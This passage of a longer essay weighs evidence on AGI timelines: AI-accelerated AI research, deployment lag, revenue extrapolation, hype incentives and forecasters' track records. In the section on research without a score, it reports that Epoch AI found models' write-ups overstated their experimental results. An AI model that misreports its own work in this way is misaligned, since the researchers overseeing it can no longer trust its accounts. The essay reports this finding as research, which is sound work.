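Even a true fourfold gain in staff productivity would make research less than four times faster. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if a company spends its money efficiently, each input's share of the budget shows how much research depends on it. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Making staff four times as productive would then raise research output by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, and making them 2.7 times as productive would raise it by a factor of about 1.4.

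OpenAI's figures suggest that the use of agents is growing quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents in the company's research organisation do 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026 they were still doing less work than the staff. These figures measure effort rather than useful results, so they include any time agents spend on experiments that weren't worth running.

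Results are harder to attribute to AI. METR (2026) notes that companies mostly report AI's successes, and that faster progress shows up only after the new models exist. Even a clear speed-up, such as the faster improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss, could have come from AI, people or extra chips.

### Running experiments and choosing them

AI is already better than people at some parts of research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The gain depends on how slow the code was to begin with, so this result doesn't mean a real training run would go 52 times faster.

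Claude has also run a whole research project on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, scored by the share of a performance gap that the method closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and a team of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and the score, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which is the difficulty Erdil describes.

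Anthropic then tested whether Claude could choose the next step. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, five months earlier, was 51%.

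Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice could have been better, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. On a separate set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, the model would choose better than the researcher more often than not only if the researcher's choice could have been better more than two thirds of the time. The test is good evidence that models are improving, but not that they have better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

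*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models and people under the same conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research problems and recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each person or model only designed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use a single H100 chip for 40 hours.

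The best model, Opus 5.5, used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the expert took 40 hours of chip time to reach a result, the model could match it in about 17. This efficiency is the best reply so far to the objection that chips are scarce, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer chips. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

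The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models are mostly reaching good solutions sooner, which in the table's terms gets more out of a fixed supply of chips but doesn't make the hard ideas easier to find. None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. But neither did any of the experts' solutions, so the test doesn't show whether people are better at inventing things.

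TasteVal also gives the researcher a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of each of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few problems this could be chance. If that pattern holds, working without a clear score sets models back by one doubling of efficiency, or about three months at the recent pace.

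### Research without a score

AI models do much worse on tests that require a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them.

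The 2% may be a poor measure of what Anthropic's models can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that they could not test the company's strongest model for this reason, so they used Claude Opus 4.8.

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data no longer matches what a model expects. For each paper, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' work as if for a leading conference. They scored one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

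The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the 11 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents began with ideas much like those the human authors had started with, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

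Criticism didn't help the agents much. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, and the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response. Neither agent started over, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in similar ways, but it used up its budget after two days.

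Two papers are a small sample, and the models used are no longer the best available. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions differently themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the reviewers made specific complaints, including that data were handpicked and that a sweeping conclusion was drawn from a few failed attempts.

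The weakness appears in much larger samples too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that people in the same fields later published. The agents were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers chose. This method penalises good ideas that nobody else had, so it measures how closely AI resembles human researchers more than how good its ideas are. The same limitation applies to Baig and colleagues' test, in which Fable 5 agreed with experienced safety researchers less often than those researchers agreed with one another.

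Together, these results support a narrower version of Erdil's first objection. Engineering is no longer much of an obstacle in AI research, but AI is bad at deciding whether an idea deserves a better test or a project needs a fresh start, and it is worst at this when it has no score to guide it. Much of AI development does have a score, though. For example, researchers can measure whether a change to pretraining lowers the loss. That work is hard to automate because testing changes at full scale is expensive.

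### How much acceleration short timelines need

Timelines could be short even without a runaway loop. In the earlier example of a chip shortage, effective compute grew 5.7-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of three. If AI made algorithmic progress twice as fast, that factor would be nine and effective compute would grow 17-fold a year, faster than the twelvefold growth behind Todd's forecast, even with the shortage. A 500-fold increase would then take 2.2 years instead of 3.6.

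The estimates above put research output at 1.4 to 1.6 times its usual level, which is somewhat less than double, though Davidson thinks AI has already roughly doubled it. At 1.5 times the usual pace, algorithms would improve 5.2-fold and effective compute would grow about tenfold each year. AI might therefore make up for most of a chip shortage without starting an explosion, if the extra research doesn't hit a bottleneck of its own.

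Even if AI speeds up its own development, the gains may not extend to the abilities that AGI needs. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skill of improving algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop requires only the narrow skill. Software efficiency could therefore improve rapidly, along with AI's mathematics and programming, while AI remained poor at work that requires data nobody has collected. For example, an automated researcher can't learn from inside a data centre how a particular hospital or café operates.

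## Deployment lag

Deployment lag is the delay between AI being able to do a task and people widely using it for that task. AI can't change how a hospital or a café operates until people there start using it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that most American firms still used AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026, although adoption was growing rapidly.

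Sceptics draw three different conclusions from slow adoption:

- AI's effects will come late, even if AGI comes soon.
- AGI itself will come late, because developers can't build it without wide adoption.
- AI still lacks abilities that employers need, which is why they don't use it more.

Critics of short timelines often argue both that AI's effects will lag behind its abilities and that AI still lacks important abilities, but these are rival explanations for why firms leave AI unused. If an AI could already do the work, a firm's slowness to adopt it is little evidence about the AI's abilities, whereas if the AI can't do the work, the firm isn't being slow. Someone can apply each explanation to different jobs, but can't count the same unused AI as evidence for both.

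### Why factories took 40 years to gain from electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. For nearly 40 years afterwards, according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners arranged the machines around the shafts. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved them little. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and laid out the building in the order of production. They also had to change how they organised, hired and trained workers, which they could learn only by experiment.

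Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University use this history in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. They distinguish between inventing a method, such as the language model, building products with it, and getting those products adopted. A breakthrough in methods can happen suddenly, but product development and adoption have their own speed limits.

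Early figures for chatbots seem to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. About 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. They reply that personal computers were expensive, and that such figures count someone who uses a chatbot once a month the same as someone who uses it all day.

They also expect that making AI reliable enough for important work will be slow. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving, which provides data for better software. But their development took over two decades, because at each stage the cars had to be safe enough to move to the next. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat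 this process in every industry, and sometimes in every company. Privacy concerns and regulation also limit what organisations such as hospitals can share with developers.

Measured productivity can even fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose 10 of a firm's 100 workers spend a year redesigning its work around a new technology. Output that year falls by 10%, because nobody counts the redesign as output. If all 100 workers are then 25% more productive, output rises from 90% of the old level to 125%. An economist with data from only the first year would think the technology had done harm. But a firm that wasted the year on a useless technology would show the same 10% fall, so early productivity figures are poor evidence for either side.

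Slow deployment does not imply that AGI is far away. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI benefits or harms people mainly when somebody uses it. They argue that society will change slowly, so their argument does not rebut a forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2028.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made their position clearer still in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but human and organisational change to set the pace for society. In medicine, for example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they want research on making trials faster. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that a program can check and its results on open-ended ones, and they mention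 the two AI-written research papers that expert reviewers rejected. The chasm they describe is in AI's abilities, so they rely on both explanations, for different kinds of work.

### Why firms can hire an immigrant at once

In December 2025 Patel called deployment lag "cope", an excuse for models that couldn't do most jobs. He quoted a comparison by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* criticises economists for treating future AI as just another tool. Byrnes argued that skilled and enterprising immigrants find work or start companies as soon as they arrive, without anyone redesigning the economy for them, and that an AGI could fit in the same way.

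Patel thought that AI would be even easier to hire. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Recruiting people is risky because an employer can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, but a company could run any number of copies of a model that had already worked well. He concluded that if models were as capable as people, companies would be spending trillions of dollars a year on them.

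The comparison works less well in some fields. A surgeon who moves to another country may need years of retraining to get a licence, however skilled she is, and a regulator could make an AI wait at least as long. Immigrants also usually join a firm a few at a time, under managers who know how to supervise people. A firm that took on ten thousand new workers in a week would have to reorganise before most of them could be useful. But neither licensing nor the difficulty of absorbing many workers at once explains why a small marketing agency with too much work would turn down one cheap, competent AI employee.

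Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around the electric motor because it couldn't adapt to them, whereas an immigrant starting a job learns how the workplace operates. AI in 2026 was somewhere between the two. A coding agent could explore an unfamiliar program by itself, but it still lacked continual learning. The better AI becomes at learning how a workplace operates, the less its users will have to prepare. Electrification may therefore be a good guide to how firms will adopt today's AI, but not to how they would adopt AGI.

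### Which explanation fits the evidence

Reluctance to adopt AI can't explain its poor results at organisations that are eager to use it. Andon Labs and Epoch AI both study AI, yet the AI managers of Andon Labs' café and shop kept making basic mistakes, and even the two top models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Missing abilities better explain why AI fell short at running a business and at doing a whole research job.

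Another test is how spending on AI rises over time. If firms mainly need time to reorganise, it should rise gradually, regardless of when new models come out. If they are waiting for AI that works, it should jump when a much better model comes out.

After coding agents became reliable enough for sizeable projects in December 2025, Anthropic's revenue grew for five and a half months at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a full year, according to Wiblin. In May 2026 its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. The gross margin on running its models (the share of revenue left after paying for the computing) had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year, so it wasn't winning customers by selling at a loss, though people disagree about which costs to count. The growth won't continue at this pace, which Wiblin points out would make Anthropic's revenue equal to current world GDP in early 2028,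 but it shows how quickly customers can adopt a product once it is good enough.

This supports Patel's view that ability was the main obstacle, at least in programming, but it also makes his conclusion harder to defend. In December 2025 he argued that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what knowledge workers earn, and that this showed how limited the models were. Three orders would have been closer, since Erdil put the industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars that April. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for a combined $200 billion a year, about a hundredth of the $20 trillion that remote workers earn. By the same reasoning, this rapid growth is evidence that AI is gaining the important abilities it lacked, or that customers need fewer of them than Patel thought.

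Programmers may be a special case. They can often try a new tool without asking anyone, and their tests quickly show whether its work is good. A nurse can't try a new system for planning treatment without permission, or quickly find out whether its plans are good. Spending on AI in hospitals might therefore stay low for years after AI became good enough, and anyone using Patel's method would mistake the low spending for a lack of ability.

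### When slow adoption would delay AGI itself

Whether slow adoption delays AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI arrives when AI does most of the work that people are now paid for, it will arrive later if employers are slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the most valuable work would keep changing. When a machine takes over a task, the task gets cheaper and people turn to work that machines can't yet do, so machines can never do all of the most valuable work. But if AGI means AI that can match people at most cognitive work, its arrival date doesn't depend on whether anyone uses it.

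Adoption also matters if revenue has to pay for further progress. The objection, as Todd described it in 2025, is that AI will remain a tool and earn too little to justify training runs above $10 billion. Todd himself thought much cheaper software could quickly create hundreds of billions of dollars of value, enough to fund the next models. So far he has been closer to the truth. At its May 2026 revenue and margin, Anthropic had about $33 billion a year left after the cost of running its models. That is more than three times the price of a $10 billion training run, though it also had to cover research, salaries and everything else.

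The larger investment plans leave less room for customers to adopt AI slowly. Wiblin estimates that the data centres built in 2026 cost roughly $600 billion and need to bring in about that much revenue every year to earn a good return, because their chips have a short useful life. That is three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were expected to be earning by the end of the year. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that total capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet was on course to pass $800 billion in 2026, exceeding the cash from their operations for the first time. Such companies increasingly depend on leases, joint ventures and private lenders. Lenders may not be willing to wait years for customers to reorganise, as a technology company with large profits can.

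Developers might also need wide adoption to give their systems experience. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asks in its subtitle whether AGI can be developed "in an Ivory Tower." If an AI can learn to manage a hospital ward only by working on one, hospitals that exclude AI also prevent it from getting better at the job.

Todd replies that AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for anyone. He is right about the speed of adoption, since Anthropic and OpenAI already rely on AI for much of that work. For AI research, his reply also deals with the need for experience, because AI companies produce plenty of it themselves.

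Automated AI research would still depend on AI companies' customers and investors to pay for the chips. It would lead to AGI only if the automated researchers could then supply what the AI lacks in other fields. Better algorithms could help an AI learn more from a week on a hospital ward, but the hospital would still have to let it in. So slow adoption is a weak argument against automated AI research by 2030 and a stronger one against AI that can do nearly every job by then.

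### Erdil's extrapolation from revenue

Erdil's 20-year forecast for remote work rests partly on revenue, which he considers the most reliable trend to extend. No benchmark measures whether AI can do all remote work, but if it could, its revenue should approach what remote workers are paid. Erdil estimated that figure in three steps:

1. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. That makes about $7.4 trillion a year.
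2. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so the same share worldwide would be about $30 trillion.
3. Most countries have fewer such jobs than the United States, so he lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

He then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which supplies chips to most of the industry and publishes its accounts every quarter. At its long-run growth rate, that revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years, or around 2032.

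Erdil thought this was too fast. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annual revenue had grown by a steady $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which he thought was much too slow. He chose a path in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% every time revenue doubles. He pointed to internet companies, whose revenue growth slowed sharply after 2000.

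The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If revenue starts at R and multiplies by g each year, the time to reach $20 trillion is

log($20 trillion / R) / log g

Wiblin put the AI industry's revenue at over $50 billion a year in mid-2026. Growing from $50 billion to $20 trillion would take a 400-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings. The table shows how long this takes at three starting growth rates, first if the rate stays steady and then if it falls each time revenue doubles. If the rate falls by 30% each time, each doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before.

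| Growth at the start | Steady growth | Rate falls 10% per doubling | Rate falls 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 8.6 years | 13 years | 49 years |
| 4 times a year | 4.3 years | 6.7 years | 25 years |
| 8 times a year | 2.9 years | 4.5 years | 16 years |

Forecasters can start from the same revenue and get a date of 2029 or 2075. Erdil wrote that the 30% figure affects the date but not his broader conclusion, because any slowdown would imply a wait of decades. That is wrong for most of the table. For example, with a 10% fall per doubling, even revenue that at first only doubles each year reaches the target in 13 years.

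The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an eightfold annual rate over six months of 2026, which would put them in the bottom row. But those six months began with a breakthrough in coding agents, so they are a poor guide to the next three years. Erdil is right that growth this fast usually slows, but the history of one earlier industry isn't enough to determine how soon.

The $20 trillion threshold is also doubtful, because it assumes that AI will earn as much as the people it replaces. Competition between AI companies should push prices down towards the cost of running the models. If prices fell to 3% of the cost of human work, the figure for METR's software tasks, the threshold would be $600 billion, 3.6 doublings from $50 billion. But AI companies could reach $600 billion even if AI couldn't do most remote jobs, by selling far more of what it does well, such as writing code.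 Nvidia's revenue is an even less reliable guide, because its customers buy chips based on what they expect AI to earn later.

Erdil makes a better point about revenue per chip. In April 2025, AI revenue was roughly $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip, about the same as world GDP per person. That figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, although models had become much more capable. Revenue had grown only because companies had installed more chips. Erdil saw no reason to expect revenue per chip to rise dramatically before AI had automated much of the economy, and would not have been surprised if it fell by 2030.

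The trend in 2026 went the other way. If revenue grew eightfold in a year while the world's AI computing power tripled, each unit of computing power would bring in 2.7 times as much revenue as before. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't the whole industry, and some of their growth may have come at the expense of competitors. But the rent for old H100 chips has also risen, so customers seem to be getting more value from each chip, as one would expect if the models had become more useful.

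### Jobs and output in 2026

National statistics had changed much less by then. Carollo and colleagues found that AI had small and somewhat mixed effects on the American labour market, with some evidence of an impact on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. US productivity growth had risen in recent years, but most of the increase began before generative AI spread, so they attribute it mainly to other causes. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity. It has the three marks of a general-purpose technology: it is spreading widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions.

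AI has had clearer effects on investment. Spending on data centres and their equipment was running at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, when the economist Jason Furman estimated its effect on the US economy in November 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the data centre boom, and concluded in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

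Imports explain most of the difference. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP, made up about one percentage point of that. Rising share prices also encouraged people to spend, and together with the buildout they had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. The true effects may be somewhat larger. Furman notes in *What If?*, a collection of similar simulations, that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it from data for calmer times.

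Furman's figures measure the effect of building data centres and of higher share prices, not how useful AI is. A data centre adds to demand while it is being built, even if nobody ever uses it. Furman left out any productivity gains from using AI. He believes a small increase in productivity has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

One should expect small signs at this level of revenue. If 2.5% of US GDP is $840 billion, then GDP is about $34 trillion, and $200 billion of AI revenue is about 0.6% of it. Suppose all the customers were American and AI was worth twice what they paid. Their net gain would be another 0.6% of GDP, spread over at least a couple of years, and normal swings in productivity could easily hide that. The figure would be equally small whether firms were slow to use a very capable AI or quick to use a limited one. And if AI took over research at three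 or four AI companies, the change might not show up in these statistics until the results reached customers.

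## Hype incentives and the views of outsiders

If AI took over research at a few companies before national statistics showed any change, outsiders would at first have to rely on what those companies told them. But the companies gain from being believed. Investors will pay more for a stake in a company that may soon automate most office work than in one that sells a good coding tool. Researchers want to work where the breakthrough will happen, and governments consult the people who seem about to make it. Sceptics therefore argue that predictions of AGI within a few years by Altman, Amodei or Hassabis are weak evidence of when it will arrive.

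Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away is unlikely to found a company to build it, so company leaders can be sincere and still be an unrepresentative group. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that he had said little about the benefits of powerful AI partly because companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists. He also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting what you have invested in. He has talked a lot about the dangers instead, but warning that a product may soon threaten the world also advertises its power.

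### How much a prediction is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far someone should change their mind after hearing a prediction. Let A be the claim that AGI will arrive within five years. Then

odds of A afterwards = odds of A before × (chance of the prediction if A is true ÷ chance of the prediction if A is false)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is close, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that the head of an AI company would predict it 90% of the time if it is close, and 60% of the time if it isn't, because of his incentives. His prediction is then 1.5 times as likely if AGI is close, so hearing it should raise the listener's odds to 4.5 to 7, a probability of 39%. If the executive would make the prediction whatever the evidence, it is equally likely either way and the listener should stay at 30%.

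Agreement among several leaders adds less evidence than one might expect, because they have similar incentives and read the same research. If three of them had formed their views independently, the combined ratio would be 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the listener's probability would be 59%. But if all three would have made the prediction in exactly the same circumstances, the second and third predictions add nothing.

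On these numbers, silence would be more informative than a prediction. The leader stays silent 10% of the time if AGI is close and 40% of the time if it isn't, so his silence should lower the listener's estimate from 30% to about 10%. A leader's move to a later date is informative for a similar reason. In early 2025, Hassabis went from "three to five years" to five to ten, and hype can't explain that change. It also makes his June 2026 forecast of "only a few years" a little more credible, because it showed that he was willing to lengthen his forecast.

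### Evidence that doesn't depend on the leaders

A listener who ignores the leaders goes back to 30%, not to zero. To argue for a lower estimate, a sceptic would have to find fault with the evidence behind the 30%, or show that leaders are more likely to predict AGI when it is far away than when it is near, perhaps because their companies are short of money.

Much of that evidence comes from people who don't sell AI. Anyone with enough computing power can check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic's desire for investors doesn't affect the result. METR sets its own tasks and times its own human experts. The Center for AI Safety used human judges when it scored Fable 5 at 15.8% on freelance projects. These measurements have weaknesses, but they don't depend on a chief executive's motives.

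The hype argument does apply to figures the companies produce about themselves. Anthropic reported the 41.3% score for Fable 5.2 without identifying the judges, and its own staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Companies also choose which results to publish.

A forecast that doesn't define its terms deserves even less weight. The investor Nathan Benaich ends his *State of AI Report 2026* with nine predictions for the following 12 months, and the last is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it is the only one of the nine that depends on an undefined term, so nobody can say what would count as a miss. Benaich scores his other predictions each year, and of the previous ten he judged two right, five partly right and three wrong.

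### What insiders can see

The usual reply is that company leaders know things the public doesn't, since they use new models months before anyone else. In 2026, for example, OpenAI solved hundreds of mathematical problems with a model it had not released.

METR checked some of this private knowledge. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index since October 2025, up from about 15 before. Its best estimate of the speed-up was 1.9-fold, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

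Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was annoyed that so many people changed their forecasts because of METR's report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he asked why anyone needed three people from METR before believing them. The hype argument explains why. A company would probably claim to be speeding up whether or not it was, while METR had much less reason to, so the claim is stronger evidence when it comes from METR. But outsiders still can't check everything in the report. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but the public version leaves out the evidence.

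Private knowledge is also more useful for near-term forecasts than for later ones. Someone who has used a model due for release next spring knows what the public will have then, which is a good reason to trust their forecasts for 2027 but a weaker one to trust their forecasts for 2030.

Another reply is that people with little to gain agree with the leaders. Kokotajlo, whose timelines have usually been among the shortest, left OpenAI in 2024 in what Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a dramatic split. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes". Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this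 was "not a marketing stunt". He added, in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives tone down their views for the press.

Such people make it hard to believe that the whole industry is pretending, but they are weaker evidence that the industry is right, because they come from the same self-selected group. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the late summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. The interviews don't show whether this was because the company researchers knew more or because people who expected explosive growth were more likely to join a company.

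Critics have incentives as well. LeCun now works on a rival kind of AI, which will be worth much less if language models turn out to be enough for AGI. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting the industry's claims. Academics who study other methods compete with language model researchers for students and grants. Forecasters who predict that AGI will arrive soon also get attention for it, even if they own no shares in AI companies. Since nearly everyone in the debate has some motive, people's past predictions are a better guide to their reliability than their incentives are.

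### The leaders' record

The best-known failed predictions concern self-driving cars. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started its first small paid service in 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was well ahead but had only about 2,000 cars in commercial service that August. Musk had seen unreleased versions of Tesla's software, which shows that inside knowledge can be little help in forecasting when the hard part is making a system reliable in unusual situations.

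In March 2025, Amodei made his most quoted dated prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known predictions, lists this as a miss. But by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, so at his own company Amodei was wrong by only about a year.

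By September 2026 the same website had settled five predictions and counted only one as correct, which was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce that year. One in five is a poor score, but the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and those with the earliest dates are settled first. Altman's prediction also missed only narrowly, as coding agents became reliable enough for sizeable projects in December 2025.

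In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. He found that the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. Anyone who had assumed that the leaders' six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

Todd's rule can also give a rough range for a longer forecast. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything in about two years. Multiplying that wait by between one and three gives a date between early 2027 and early 2031. Musk's robotaxis have already taken more than seven times as long as he predicted, and a similar delay would move Amodei's date to 2039 or later. Todd's rule comes mostly from forecasts of what AI can do on a computer, while Musk's prediction also required a physical product that regulators and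 passengers would accept. Amodei's forecast is more like the ones behind Todd's rule when it concerns AI research, and more like Musk's when it concerns hospitals.

### The sceptics' record

People who expected slow progress have often made larger mistakes. LeCun's example of the object on the table failed within months. According to Todd, AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI proved one of those seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

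Enthusiasts got the same question wrong in the other direction. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such forecasts, quotes one who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. His forecast was off by less than a year, compared with 28 years for the researchers.

Forecasts of test scores and revenue were also mostly too low. Todd was more bullish than most members of a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, but he still underestimated AI's scores on the two benchmarks below.

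| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Todd found that they and the general public underestimated AI progress the most.

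Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the scores at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, they predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was 20 points, on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was also too low.

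The most detailed forecast by believers in short timelines was too fast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might automate its own development during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its numbers in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff in the scenario would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

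Sceptics' predictions were most accurate about work that is hard to measure and about the economy. Marcus predicted that no single AI would solve more than four of a list of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this correct. But when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics that July, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Optimists have therefore been more accurate about tasks that a program can check, and sceptics about whole jobs.

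### What researchers and forecasters expect

The most cited survey is by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. This survey produced the medians of 2047 for AI that beats people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The respondents gave a 10% chance that the first would happen by 2027. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted a year before, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two. AI Impacts published the results of a newer survey, from 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The 2054 date for mathematics comes from that survey.

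Even the dates from one survey depend partly on the analysis. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 50% chance by 2045. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine thousands of curves into one. Both steps call for judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

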